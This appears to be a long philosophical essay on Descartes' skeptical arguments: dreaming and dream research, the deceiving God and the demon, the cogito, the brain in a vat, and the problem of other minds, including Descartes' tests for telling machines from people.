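In the 1950s, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm defended a more radical reply, that we experience nothing when we dream, so no present experience could be a dream. Windt (2013) sets out his reasoning in *Reporting dream experience*. Malcolm took from Wittgenstein the idea that the criteria we use for applying a word determine its meaning. For Malcolm, our only criterion for saying that someone dreamed is that he tells a dream when he wakes up. Nothing he does in bed can count, because a man who talks in his sleep is partly awake, and a person who is conscious in any way is, by definition, not sound asleep. To someone who is sound asleep, Malcolm wrote, "things cannot even seem". If so, nobody could be asleep and mistakenly think he was awake, and Descartes' worry would make no sense.

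Malcolm knew that people describe their dreams in the words they use for experiences. He replied that if a man climbed a mountain in a dream, it does not follow that he climbed one while asleep, and that a man who was frightened in a dream likewise need not have been frightened while asleep.

Few philosophers accepted Malcolm's view. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected that we can justify a claim about someone's mind without a strict criterion, by showing that the claim belongs to a simple and plausible explanation that makes good predictions. On their account, brain activity or movement during sleep may be evidence of dreaming without changing what "dreaming" means. Hilary Putnam thought that Malcolm had invented a hidden rule of language. He wrote that a dictionary-maker would notice that pediatricians are doctors but would find no such connection between dreams and the impressions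 people have on waking.

Thomas Nagel's criticism of Malcolm matters most for the argument from dreaming. Nagel pointed out that even if Malcolm is right that we cannot correctly call anything in sleep an "experience", this is a fact about how we use a word, and a great deal may still go on in our minds while we dream. The meditator can then ask whether what goes on in dreams is going on in his mind now.

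Daniel Dennett thought that the question was empirical. In 1976 he proposed that the brain might produce a dream without any experience during sleep, by inserting a ready-made memory at the moment of waking, like a cassette. The French scholar Alfred Maury had suggested something similar in 1861. He had dreamed at length about the French Revolution, ending with his execution by guillotine, and woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. The story seemed to have been building up to a blow that nobody could have foreseen, so Maury supposed that he had dreamed all of it in the instant of waking. Dennett argued that dream reports alone cannot show whether a dream was experienced during sleep, because the sleeper would report the same dream either way.

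If the cassette hypothesis were true, step 2 would be false, because the meditator is having an experience now, and dreamers would only ever seem to remember having had one. He would therefore know that he is awake. But Dennett thought that, in general, we cannot use memory to distinguish an experience we had from one that was merely inserted. The meditator could then no longer trust his memory of having walked over to the fire, and the coherence test depends on such memories.

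### What sleepers can report and signal

Sleep researchers study dreams by waking people at chosen moments and asking what they were experiencing. In 1953, Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman described regular periods of sleep in which the eyes move rapidly, now called REM sleep. According to Windt, they questioned sleepers 27 times in connection with these eye movements and got detailed dreams 20 times. In 2000, Nielsen published dream-report rates of 81.9 percent after REM sleep and 43 percent after non-REM sleep. A later review, *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, found averages of 83.4 and 59.5 percent across studies averaging about 27 participants and 92 awakenings. The non-REM rate varies partly because researchers define dreaming differently and wake people at different times, according to *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness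 and non-rapid eye movement sleep*.

Dreams in REM and non-REM sleep also differ in kind. *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis* covers 146 dream reports from 20 people, collected over 198 awakenings. They recalled dreams after about 91 percent of awakenings from REM sleep and 72 percent of awakenings from N2, a stage of non-REM sleep. About three quarters of the REM reports described an ongoing story, compared with 44 percent of the N2 reports, which more often contained only isolated images. The REM dreams are closer to what the meditator needs for step 2, because his dream of the fire has to be at least as coherent as an ordinary evening.

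These rates connect dreaming with the state of the sleeping brain, as we would expect if dreams happened during sleep. They do not refute Dennett, since the brain might insert memories more often when it wakes from REM sleep. Malcolm was not persuaded either, because he thought that researchers who treated REM sleep as a sign of dreaming were no longer talking about dreaming.

Signals that sleepers send while still dreaming are much harder for either of them to explain away. Keith Hearne, in 1978, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues, in 1981, asked experienced lucid dreamers to sleep in a laboratory and move their eyes in a prearranged pattern, such as right-left-right-left, as soon as they realized they were dreaming. Sleepers can do this because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles. The pattern appeared on the recordings of their eye movements, and after waking they confirmed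 that they had been lucid. A memory inserted at the moment of waking could not have produced a signal several minutes earlier. Other researchers have used such signals to time actions in dreams, and found that some take slightly longer than in waking life.

Four laboratory groups later held conversations with dreamers. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* describes tests of 36 people, including frequent lucid dreamers, people with little experience of lucid dreaming and one patient with narcolepsy. The experimenters asked them questions during REM sleep, and the dreamers replied with eye movements or by tensing facial muscles. Six people gave a total of 29 correct answers.

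Some scientists doubt that people who give these signals are fully asleep. Mota-Rolim (2020), in *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming*, writes that it is not yet clear whether anyone can move their eyes deliberately in pure REM sleep, and cites brain recordings which suggest that lucid dreaming is a mixture of REM sleep and waking. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* associates signaling almost always with arousal from sleep. Malcolm could use this, since he said that people who talk in their sleep are not fully asleep either. But he would then lose his answer to Descartes, because if a person can lie in bed half asleep and seem to see a room that is not there, the meditator can ask whether he is in that state.

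Lucid dreamers are also unusual because they know that they are dreaming, whereas the meditator fears dreams in which people do not know this. Some evidence about ordinary dreams comes from people with REM sleep behavior disorder, who lack the usual paralysis. They may run or fight off an attacker while asleep, and the dreams they report on waking often match what they did. Together, these findings make it very likely that dreams are experiences, but they do not show that a dream can be exactly like sitting by a fire.

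### Whether dreamers believe their dreams

Ernest Sosa accepts that dreamers have experiences but denies that they believe what they dream. Hamdo (2025), in *Imagination and belief in dreams*, quotes Sosa's slogan, "to dream is to imagine, not to hallucinate". If a lion chases me in my dream, it does not follow that anything chases me while I dream. Sosa thinks the same is true of beliefs, so if I believe in my dream that I am awake, I am only imagining that I believe it.

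When I ask myself whether I am awake, I can believe that I am, believe that I am not, or suspend judgment. If I really believe that I am awake, I must be right, because in a dream I would not really believe anything. I know in advance that this belief would be right, but I don't know that about disbelieving or suspending judgment, so belief is the best choice. Sosa concludes that "I think, therefore I am awake" is as secure as "I think, therefore I am".

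Ichikawa gives several reasons to think that dream beliefs are not real beliefs. They have no proper connection with perception, do not lead to action, and could not be discovered by watching the sleeper. They also come and go without any revision of what a person has believed for years. A man can dream that his brother is a bishop without reconciling this with what he knows about his brother. But the point about action is weaker than the others. People with REM sleep behavior disorder do seem to act on their dreams, so the rest of us may lie still only because we are paralyzed.

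Even if Sosa is right that dreamers imagine things rather than believe them, his argument may not help the meditator. Ichikawa agreed with him about dreams in a 2008 paper but thought that skepticism survived. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if imagining and believing feel the same from the inside, it would be irresponsible to conclude that we are awake merely because dreams do not involve belief. The meditator would then wonder whether he believes something or only imagines it, instead of fearing that his belief is false. Stroud's version of the argument from dreaming does not depend on false beliefs anyway, since its third step is only that a person who dreams something does not thereby know it.

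Ichikawa has since become much more sympathetic to Sosa, and now thinks his earlier criticism confused believing something with seeming to believe it. Sosa's evidence that he is awake is the belief itself, which a dreamer does not have, and it does not matter that a dreamer has something that feels like it. Ichikawa uses the same view of evidence against Windt. Anyone who accepts this view can already answer the meditator by counting the perception of the fire as evidence, whether or not dreamers have beliefs, so Sosa's theory of dreams seems to add little.

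Hamdo argues that Sosa has misidentified what makes dreams troubling. In his view, dreams consist of vivid images that arise involuntarily and feel like belief, even though the dreamer forms none. He claims that this immersive quality is enough to sustain dream skepticism, because people can be "experientially deceived even if not doxastically mistaken" (mistaken in what they believe). He concedes that the result is not skepticism about knowledge in Sosa's technical sense. That is a large concession, because the argument from dreaming is about what the meditator knows, and an experience, however immersive, threatens his knowledge only if it gives him a reason to doubt that he is awake.

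Hamdo's point that dreams are not deliberate imaginings has some support from the fact that many people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, still dream. Research on eye movements suggests that dream images may also differ from imagination in other ways. In *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, LaBerge and colleagues asked lucid dreamers to signal with their eyes and then follow a moving target in the dream. Their eyes moved smoothly, as people's eyes do when they watch a real moving object but not when they only imagine one.

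This result is a problem for a test that Gregory proposed in 2024. We can look at one scene while picturing another, but it seems that we cannot picture two at once. So if dreaming is a kind of picturing, a person who can visualize her office while she seems to see a forest must really be seeing the forest. The test works only if dream images are imaginings, and the eye movements suggest that some are closer to perceptions. The result does not affect Sosa's claim about belief, since a dreamer might follow a target with her eyes without believing that it is there.

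### Critical thinking as a sign of being awake

In 2002, Thomas Grundmann used dream research to propose a test for whether one is awake. Dreamers seldom question what is happening to them, so Grundmann argued that a person who notices by introspection that he can reflect critically has good reason to think he is awake. Descartes' meditator passes this test easily, because he has been reflecting critically since he began.

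The best evidence against Grundmann comes from prelucid dreams, in which people wonder whether they are dreaming and get the answer wrong. Windt gives examples in *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*. A woman giving a speech in her underwear may conclude that she is certainly awake. Others reason that they cannot be dreaming because they can fly. They feel they are thinking rationally. Even people who know they are dreaming have lapses. They may try to write the dream down, while still in it, to remember it later. Windt concludes that dreamers do think, but that their thinking is often corrupt and they don't notice.

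The flying dreamer has not really reflected critically, so strictly speaking she does not satisfy Grundmann's test. She is like Hobbes' dreamer, who only dreams that his dream fits his past. Lucid dreamers do not refute the test either. Some of them can do simple sums in REM sleep, but they already know that they are asleep. A counterexample would be someone who reflected well in a dream and still concluded that she was awake. The meditator comes close to describing such a case when he says that similar thoughts have deceived him in his sleep, but he does not say how good those thoughts were. Windt's examples give the meditator a reason to check his reasoning again, which a person who is awake can do correctly.

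## The deceiver: doubt about arithmetic as well as the senses

The dreaming argument weakens trust in the senses but leaves arithmetic and geometry intact. Descartes could have started rebuilding from there if he had wanted only to cast doubt on the senses, and Forsman gives several reasons why he went further. The scholastic philosophers, who followed Aristotle and dominated the universities, accepted some truths as self-evident, such as the principle that a claim and its denial cannot both be true. Descartes wanted to examine these foundations too. Skeptics such as Montaigne had also argued that the human intellect is too weak to reach the truth, and Descartes could not have answered them by simply relying on his intellect.

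The method of doubt also gives the meditator a reason to go beyond the dream argument. If he kept his belief in arithmetic merely because dreaming does not cast doubt on it, he would be accepting that belief without examining it.

### Why a good maker is no protection

The new doubt starts from the meditator's existing belief that an all-powerful God made him. Such a God could have arranged for there to be no earth, sky, shape or size, and for all of these to seem to exist just as they do now. The meditator also notices that other people are sometimes wrong about things they think they know perfectly. He asks whether he might go wrong in the same way every time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square.

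One reply is that God is supremely good and would not deceive him. But the meditator does sometimes make mistakes. If God's goodness ruled out constant error, he thinks, it ought to rule out occasional error as well, and it plainly does not. Newman reconstructs this reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With the meditator's next remarks added, it runs as follows:

1. A maker who was both all-powerful and perfectly good would never let me err.
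2. I sometimes err.
3. So my maker, if I have one, lacks either power or goodness.
4. If my maker lacks goodness, he may have made me so that I go wrong even about what seems most evident.
5. If my maker lacks power, it is all the more likely that I am as badly made as that.
6. Either way, I have a reason to doubt even what seems most evident.

The first step is weak. A good teacher may let her pupils get some sums wrong but would never teach them a false multiplication table. Descartes rejects the step in the Fourth Meditation, where he argues that a perfect God may leave people free to misjudge what they do not clearly understand. But the meditator does not have this explanation yet, and his doubt does not require him to conclude that his maker lacks power or goodness. He only needs to see that some error happens whether or not his maker is good. He then cannot appeal to God's goodness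 to show that arithmetic is safe, unless he can explain why God would permit small errors but forbid large ones.

### Why a weaker maker makes things worse

Descartes argues that an atheist cannot escape the doubt by denying that there is a God to deceive anyone. He expects that some readers would rather deny so powerful a God than believe that everything else is uncertain. Instead of trying to refute them, he lets them suppose that he came to exist by fate, by chance or through a continuous series of events. He replies that error is an imperfection, so the less power they give to whatever produced him, the more probable it is that he is imperfect enough to err all the time. He repeats the argument in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644).

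For this reason John Carriero, a commentator on the *Meditations*, calls it the "imperfect-nature doubt". On this reading, the meditator is asking whether his mind is fit to find the truth, and the deceiving God is one of several ways to raise that question. Later passages in Descartes support this reading. In the Sixth Meditation, for example, the meditator recalls, without mentioning a deceiver, that he had found nothing to rule out that his natural constitution made him prone to error even in what seemed most true.

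Forsman reads the passage similarly, and points out that God would only have to give the meditator a mind that misses the truth when it is working normally, rather than interfere each time he did a sum. Late medieval philosophers had also discussed whether God could deceive people, but most thought he would have to perform a miracle, interrupting the common course of nature. In Descartes' scenario, error may be the common course of nature, so Buridan's assurance that the senses work reliably in the ordinary course of things does not answer the doubt.

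Descartes overstates how likely a mind that came about by chance is to be wrong about everything. Such a mind may well be imperfect and still get some things right, just as a badly made clock can show the hours in the right order. A modern reader might add that ancestors who could not tell two predators from three would have left few descendants. But that reply depends on biology, which the argument from dreaming has already put in doubt, and on the reasoning now in question. The meditator can fairly say that he does not know how his mind came about, and so does not know whether its origin made it good at arithmetic, which is all his method requires.

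### How anyone can doubt that two and three make five

The man by the fire can easily describe how his belief might be false, since he might be dreaming in bed, but nobody can describe a situation in which two and three make six. The scenario therefore has to describe a thinker who is unreliable at arithmetic, and the truths of arithmetic need not change. Descartes did believe that God freely created the truths of mathematics and could have made them otherwise, but Forsman notes that the doubt works without this doctrine.

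Newman compares the meditator's mind to a calculator. If a calculator may be defective, its owner has a reason to doubt every answer it gives, including the correct ones, even if she has found no mistakes. Likewise, the meditator's belief that two and three make five may be true, but he worries that he would have found it just as evident if it were false.

When the meditator attends to a sum, he cannot help believing it, and he dares any deceiver to make two and three add up to more or less than five. When his attention moves on, he remembers that his mind may be defective, and the doubt returns. In *Meditations on Descartes's Meditations*, Carriero told Marshall that clear perception "comes and goes". Carriero also says that the meditator must learn something about the origin of his mind to establish that everything he perceives clearly and distinctly is true.

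Descartes seems to contradict himself about how strong the reasons for doubt are. In the First Meditation he calls them powerful and well-considered, but in the Third he says that any reason for doubt which depends simply on a deceiving God is "very slight". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Between Two Worlds*, a review of Carriero's commentary, Carriero treats the earlier remark as a promise that Descartes fulfils over the rest of the *Meditations*. The reviewer finds this strained and thinks that Descartes means what he says. The two remarks concern different reasons, which makes them easier to reconcile. The reason in the Third Meditation depends only on the possibility of a deceiving God, whom the meditator has no cause to believe in. The reasons in the First Meditation also cover the case in which there is no such God, so together they leave the meditator with no reassuring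 account of his origin.

### Whether the demon is the same deceiver

At the end of the First Meditation, the meditator supposes that a malicious demon, supremely powerful and cunning, is using all his energy to deceive him. Commentators disagree about whether this demon is the same being as the deceiving God. Newman thinks they are the same, because both are supremely powerful and lack goodness, and because the meditator hesitates over the name in the Second Meditation, where he wonders whether there is "some God, by whatever name I call him", who puts thoughts into his mind.

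The French historian Henri Gouhier thought the deceiving God and the demon were two separate deceivers, and Forsman agrees. The meditator has already decided to withhold his assent before he mentions the demon, and he brings it in only to counteract his habit of returning to his old opinions. The demon also has a narrower range than the deceiving God. The meditator's list of illusions includes sky, air, earth, colors, shapes, sounds and his own body, but not arithmetic.

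In 1647 two theologians at Leiden accused Descartes of blasphemy for holding that God is a deceiver. He answered that he had expressly distinguished the supremely good God from the malicious demon. His reply is evidence that the Meditations has two distinct deceivers, but the accusation gave him an obvious reason to insist on the distinction.

Forsman is right that the demon is an aid to concentration, whether or not we count him as a separate being. The meditator gives no argument that the demon exists or probably exists. The argument for doubting arithmetic comes earlier, in the paragraphs about the meditator's maker. Many readers remember only the demon, and they are likely to think of the doubt as a more elaborate dream in which someone feeds the meditator false experiences.

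### What resists the doubt

The meditator begins the Second Meditation by looking for one thing that is certain, as Archimedes asked for one fixed point from which to move the earth. He has persuaded himself that there is no sky, no earth, no minds and no bodies. But if he persuaded himself of something, he existed. And if a deceiver is deceiving him, he exists, because nobody can deceive a person who isn't there. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is necessarily true every time he says or thinks it. Philosophers call this the cogito, after the Latin for "I think, therefore I am", which Descartes uses elsewhere but not in the *Meditations*.

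The cogito works only in the first person. The meditator cannot conclude with the same certainty that Mersenne thinks and therefore exists, since he may have dreamed Mersenne up. Each reader has to go through the reasoning for herself.

The cogito also works only in the present tense. As Newman explains, the meditator cannot infer from his memory of thinking last Tuesday that he existed then, since he may only be dreaming that he did. Nor can he infer that he will exist tomorrow. He says that his existence is certain for as long as he is thinking, and that if he stopped thinking altogether he might cease to exist.

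The premise must also be about thinking. "I am walking, therefore I exist" fails because the meditator may have no legs, but "I seem to be walking, therefore I exist" succeeds because seeming to walk is a kind of thinking in Descartes' broad sense, which includes doubting, willing, imagining and sensing.

At this point the meditator knows only that he exists, not what he is, and he allows that he may turn out to be the body he is pretending not to have. Bertrand Russell, following the eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg, thought that even "I exist" claimed too much, and that Descartes was entitled to say only "there are thoughts". Newman reports the reply that a pain comes with a point of view, so that to feel it is already to feel it as mine. This is a good answer, although it does not show that the same person lasts from one thought to the next. The cogito is a claim only about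 the present, so it does not depend on this.

It is harder to decide whether the cogito completely escapes the imperfect-nature doubt. Many commentators think it does. Newman argues that it does not, since the Third Meditation lists it together with two and three making five, and the meditator then says that until he knows whether God exists and can deceive, he can never be quite certain of anything else. Still, the supposition that someone is deceiving me implies that I exist but implies nothing about sums, so the meditator can recover his belief in his own existence whenever he raises the doubt. But a sufficiently defective mind might find that inference evident even if it were a bad one. Newman seems to be right if the cogito has to meet the standard of *scientia*, but it is safe by any ordinary standard.

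### God as the way out

Descartes tries to remove the doubt by proving that his maker does not deceive him. In the Third Meditation he argues that he could not have his idea of a perfect being unless such a being existed, and that a perfect being would not deceive, because deception depends on some defect. In the Fourth he blames error on people who use their free will to judge what they do not clearly understand. But he cannot help assenting to what he perceives clearly and distinctly, so if he were wrong about that, the fault would be God's. He infers that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true, including arithmetic. Antoine Arnauld, who became known as a philosopher through his objections to the *Meditations* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Antoine Arnauld*), complained that this is circular. Descartes seems to trust his proof of God because he perceives its steps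 clearly and distinctly, and to trust clear and distinct perception because God exists.

Descartes replied that he needs God only to vouch for conclusions he remembers having proved. He cannot doubt the steps of a proof while he attends to them, so he does not have to assume first that such perceptions are true. Newman reports that Descartes scholars generally reject the charge of circularity, but he sees a further difficulty: when the meditator stops attending to the proof of God, he should be able to doubt it just as he doubted arithmetic. Newman's solution is that after enough meditation, the meditator sees that God exists as directly as he sees that two is even, and can no longer make sense of a deceiver. On Carriero's reading, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, the intellect is in good contact with reality from the start and God's truthfulness only helps the meditator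 understand this, so the circle is not a problem. Neither account will help readers who are unconvinced by the proofs of God, and Bernard Williams thought the weakness of those proofs was the real trouble with Descartes' system.

### The brain in a vat

Philosophers now often replace Descartes' deceiver with a scientist. In 1968 James Cornman and Keith Lehrer imagined a cap that let its operator give the wearer any hallucination, however complete and coherent. In 1973 Gilbert Harman suggested that you might be lying on a laboratory table with wires running from a large computer into your head. In the now standard version, scientists have removed the brain from the body and keep it alive in a vat, while a computer sends it the signals it would have received from eyes, ears and skin. Hilary Putnam, who made the example famous, thought he could refute it with an argument about what the brain's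 words would mean.

The brain in a vat defeats the coherence test more thoroughly than dreams do. Most dreams are disjointed, but the computer can simulate a whole life in which people arrive through doors and yesterday's paper is still on the table. The victim could check her memories and text messages for years without finding an inconsistency.

In other respects the scenario is milder than the one Descartes described. It presupposes a physical world, since there must be a brain, a vat, a computer and something to power it. The victim is wrong about her surroundings, but she is right that there are bodies and that they take up space, which the meditator doubts. The meditator could not use this scenario to doubt that he has a body, because a brain is part of a body. Harman added that having a brain might be part of the illusion. But if there is no brain, the wires and the computer no longer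 explain the victim's experiences, and the skeptic again needs something like Descartes' God.

The brain-in-a-vat argument also does not cast doubt on arithmetic. The computer supplies false sensations, but no false sensation makes it untrue that two and three are five or prevents the victim from working it out. A skeptic could add that the scientists also interfere with her reasoning, so that wrong sums seem right to her. Arithmetic would then be in doubt, but only because her mind might be defective, a possibility Descartes had already raised. In its usual form, the brain-in-a-vat argument casts doubt on much the same beliefs as the argument from dreaming, although how many depends on how long the brain has been in the vat.

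## People in hats and coats: doubt about other minds

If a deceiver has invented the street outside the meditator's window, he has also invented the people in it, so doubt about the world covers other minds. But a person can also doubt other minds while trusting her senses completely. She can accept that the street is there, and that bodies much like hers are walking along it, yet wonder whether any of them thinks or feels anything. This doubt is domain-wide, and philosophers call the difficulty of answering it the problem of other minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Other Minds*, the passage from Descartes that they quote most often on this problem is about hats and coats.

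### What Descartes saw from the window

The passage comes in the Second Meditation, near the end of a discussion of a piece of wax. The meditator brings the wax, fresh from the honeycomb, close to the fire. Its taste, smell, color and shape change, yet everyone agrees that it is still the same wax. So what he grasped distinctly in it cannot have been any of the qualities he sensed. His understanding of the wax did not come from his imagination either, because he understands that the wax could take on more shapes than he could ever picture. He concludes that he perceives what the wax is with his mind alone.

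Descartes almost gives this conclusion up because people ordinarily say that they "see" the wax, not that they judge it to be there from its color or shape. Then he happens to look out of the window at people in the street. He would say that he sees them too, but all he actually sees is hats and coats "which could be covering automata" (or, in the French version, ghosts or artificial men moved by springs). He judges that they are people, so he has grasped by judgment what he thought he saw with his eyes.

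The example works only if the meditator is right to judge that the figures are people. If he seriously suspected that they were machines, he could hardly use the example to show how well the mind grasps what the eyes miss. He is also not looking for new things to doubt at this point. Moriarty notes that he is deliberately slipping back into his old belief in bodies to analyze what happens when we perceive them.

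Even so, Lagerspetz (2025) observes in *Was Descartes responsible for the problem of other minds?* that it is customary to present Descartes as the man who started the problem. An essay in a Spanish journal, *Is the Problem of Other Minds Present in the Philosophy of R. Descartes?*, denies that the passage about automata acknowledges any such problem, but builds one out of Descartes' other writings. The Oxford philosopher Anita Avramides takes a similar position. According to *Other Minds* (2003), a review of her book of that name, she thinks the problem results from Descartes' project, because the doubt about the demon leaves each of us immediately aware only of our own ideas. But she does not think it troubled Descartes. Vaaja (2014) explains in *Meeting Other Minds* that, on her view, he simply assumed that all and only beings with a human form have minds, so he needed no argument to infer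 a mind from a human form.

Manning goes further in *Descartes, Other Minds and Impossible Human Bodies*. He thinks doubt about other minds could be at most one more case of Descartes' doubt about the external world. To doubt other minds in particular, a philosopher has to believe that he knows his own mind directly and that a human body could live and function normally without a mind. Descartes believed the first and rejected the second. Manning credits the doubt to Géraud de Cordemoy, a later follower of Descartes who believed both and probably wrote the first book devoted to it. Descartes seems to have supplied ideas that led to the problem without noticing that they could. Manning's reading is compatible with the passage about the window, since a contraption of springs under a coat is not a living human body.

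### Two tests for a machine in human shape

In the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes asks how we could recognize a machine that looked like a person. He argues there that animals are machines, and says that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, we would have no way of telling it from the real animal. But he thinks we would have two ways of telling a machine in human shape from a real person.

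The first test is language. Descartes can imagine a machine that utters words when touched, asking what you want if you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But he cannot conceive of one that arranges words in different ways to answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test is varied action. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, which would show that it was not acting from understanding. He calls reason a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thinks no machine could have enough different organs to cope with everything that happens in life.

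Descartes says only that such a machine is impossible for all practical purposes, so his tests give only moral certainty. Cottingham, in *Immaterial soul and embodied human being*, shows that Descartes also used the argument about reason to prove that the human soul cannot come from matter and that God must have created it specially. Both uses depend on his estimate of how much a machine can do. Someone who thinks a sufficiently complicated machine could pass the tests must either credit that machine with a mind or stop relying on the tests. The tests also detect reason better than feeling. A skeptic can grant that my neighbor answers questions sensibly and still ask whether she feels pain when she burns her hand.

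Descartes was more cautious about animals in his letters. In 1649 he told the English philosopher Henry More that he thought no one could prove either that animals think or that they don't, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts. He called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. But Manning finds that when More prompted him to consider doubt about other human minds, he appealed to natural facts about the origin of the human body rather than to speech. A skeptic would ask how Descartes discovered that bodies with that origin have minds, since he could have checked only his own.

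### The automaton hypothesis

The modern skeptic drops Descartes' assumption that every living human body has a mind. The argument then runs as follows:

1. All I ever observe of other people is their behavior, including what they say.
2. An automaton with no thoughts or feelings could behave in exactly the same way.
3. So what I observe does not settle whether anyone else has a mind.
4. I have no other way of finding out.
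5. Therefore I do not know that anyone else has a mind.

Skeptics now often replace the automaton with a zombie, which in the philosophers' sense is a being with a body just like a person's but no experience at all. The zombie is a better example because an X-ray would reveal an automaton's springs.

Some philosophers start instead from pretense, since a person can groan without being in pain. Gomes, in *Scepticism About Other Minds*, explains that this makes a poor skeptical scenario because someone pretending to be in pain must want to give that impression and have some idea how to do it, so she must have a mind. Similarly, the meditator could not doubt his own existence by supposing that a demon was deceiving him.

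Avramides's *Other Minds*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the English philosopher A. J. Ayer thought step 4 was more than a fact about human senses, and that telepathy would not change it. If I came to share your headache by telepathy, I would have a headache and would still have to work out that you had one, so telepathy is "no better than the telephone". Ayer contrasted this with the past, since it is an accident that I was born too late to watch the Battle of Hastings, whereas my not being someone else is no accident.

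The argument needs a premise to get from step 3 to step 5. An infallibilist will supply one, since she holds that evidence that does not settle a question can never give knowledge of the answer. A fallibilist will ask why behavior is not at least good evidence of a mind. The first two replies below try to show that it is. The others question whether behavior is all I observe, or whether the skeptic is entitled to the automaton hypothesis.

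### Whether others have minds and what they feel

Avramides separates the "thin" doubt about what another person is thinking or feeling, which everyone has from time to time, from the "thick" doubt about whether other people think or feel at all. A skeptic can raise the thick doubt by supposing that a demon or a mad scientist has made everyone else an automaton. This doubt leads to solipsism, the view that I am alone in the universe. The argument above supports the thick doubt.

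Most philosophers before the twentieth century who worried about other people's minds seem to have had only the thin doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it apparently never occurred to Aristotle to doubt that his friends had minds. The French priest Nicolas Malebranche, writing in the 1670s, took it for granted that other people have sensations, but he thought we cannot know what theirs are like because people's eyes and ears differ so much. Locke wondered whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the same idea that a marigold produces in another's, though he thought people's ideas are usually very much alike.

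The questions within the thin doubt vary widely in difficulty. If I wonder whether a friend is angry with me, I can ask her, or wait and see whether she answers my letters. Locke's question is much harder. Asking or waiting wouldn't help, because the two men would call the same flowers by the same names and pick them out equally well.

The two doubts are also connected. If a woman knows that her husband is angry, it follows that he has a mind, so by closure she is in a position to know that too. A philosopher who accepts closure therefore cannot say that we often know what other people feel without answering the thick doubt, about whether they have minds at all. The reverse does not hold, because she could have proof that her husband has a mind without knowing that he is angry.

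### Arguing from one's own case

The traditional reply is an argument from analogy, best known in John Stuart Mill's 1865 version, which Vaaja quotes at length. Mill was answering the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who had argued that anyone who starts where Descartes did, with only his own ideas, will end up a solipsist. Mill observes in himself a regular sequence of three links: something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and he behaves in a certain way. For example, he touches a hot stove, feels pain and cries out. In other people he observes only the first and last links, but the last follows the first as regularly as it does in him. Since in his own case the first link produces the last only through the feeling, he concludes that other people have a middle link too. That link is either a feeling like his or something else, which would make them automata. He thinks it reasonable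 to apply to them the generalization he knows to be true of himself, and so to conclude that they have feelings.

The argument from analogy goes back at least to the seventh century, when the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti argued that we infer other minds from speech and action because we know how our own come about. He denied that there is an external world, so he needed a defense against solipsism. Bertrand Russell still defended an argument from analogy in 1948. He thought that if thoughts or feelings precede a kind of behavior in every case I can check, they probably precede it in most of the cases I can't.

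The usual objection is that I can check the link between feelings and behavior only in my own case, and generalizing from a single instance is normally bad reasoning. Gomes's example is that having a mole under my left arm does not entitle me to believe that everyone has one. Ayer replied that I have many instances, because I have noticed pain going with groans and anger with shouting on thousands of occasions. But these instances all come from one person, just as thousands of measurements of my own weight would not tell me what my neighbor weighs.

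Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson gave a better answer in 1972. They argued that one case can be enough if I already know that the connection is causal. Hyslop later added that the argument should rely on the principle that like causes have like effects. If states of my brain produce my pains, then similar states of yours should produce pains in you. We cannot assume the reverse, that like effects have like causes, because your groan might have a purely physical cause. According to Gomes, Mill had a similar argument in mind, and critics usually make him cruder than he was. For Mill, human beings are a natural kind, as gold is, and the same laws govern every member. A chemist who has done one proper experiment on a new element does not need to repeat it on every sample.

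This rules out the mole, since being human is obviously not what gives someone a mole. It makes the argument depend on the uniformity of nature, which Hume questioned, but nearly everything else we believe about things we have not examined depends on it too. A more specific difficulty is that nobody can check the conclusion. A surgeon who infers from one patient that human beings have livers can open up another patient and look, but I can never look for your pain and find it. Ratnakīrti, another Buddhist, raised this objection in the eleventh century and concluded that other minds do not ultimately exist, although we are right to go on treating them as if they did. Hyslop and Jackson answered that it is not obvious why checking should matter, and that if nobody can verify the conclusion, nobody can refute it either. The second point does not help, since nobody can refute the hypothesis that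 everyone else is a zombie. The first is more promising, because we cannot go back to check most of what we infer about the distant past, although Ayer would say that this is only an accident of when we were born.

Vaaja objects that the argument makes other minds merely probable, and that even a very high probability is almost as bad as no answer. This is too demanding, since most of what anyone knows about history or medicine is also merely probable. His stronger objection is that the argument misdescribes how we respond to people. Nobody who hears a child scream first notes a resemblance to his own screams. A defender of Mill can accept this and say that the argument is meant to justify our belief in other minds, however we came to hold it.

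### Minds as the best explanation

Many philosophers now prefer to argue that minds are the best explanation of how people behave. Nobody has seen an electron, but physicists believe in electrons because nothing else explains their results so well. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we have the same kind of reason to believe in other people's thoughts and feelings. He considered some rival hypotheses and thought them all implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that I am the only one whose behavior has mental causes, and that other people have mental states completely different in kind from mine. David Chalmers, who popularized the idea of zombies, wrote in 1996 that this is probably as good a solution as we are going to get.

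The single-case objection does not apply to this argument, because the argument does not start from my own case. The argument also extends to creatures that are not much like me. An octopus does not groan, but some of its behavior may be hard to explain unless it feels pain.

Andrew Melnyk thinks that behavior alone would not justify belief in other minds, and that we have to add what we know about ourselves. This seems right, at least about feelings. If I had never felt anything, I might suppose that something inside other people made them pull their hands away from stoves, but I would have no reason to suppose that it hurt. With Melnyk's addition, the argument becomes a mixture of Mill's and Pargetter's, and Melnyk thinks that a complete answer to the problem will probably need more than one approach.

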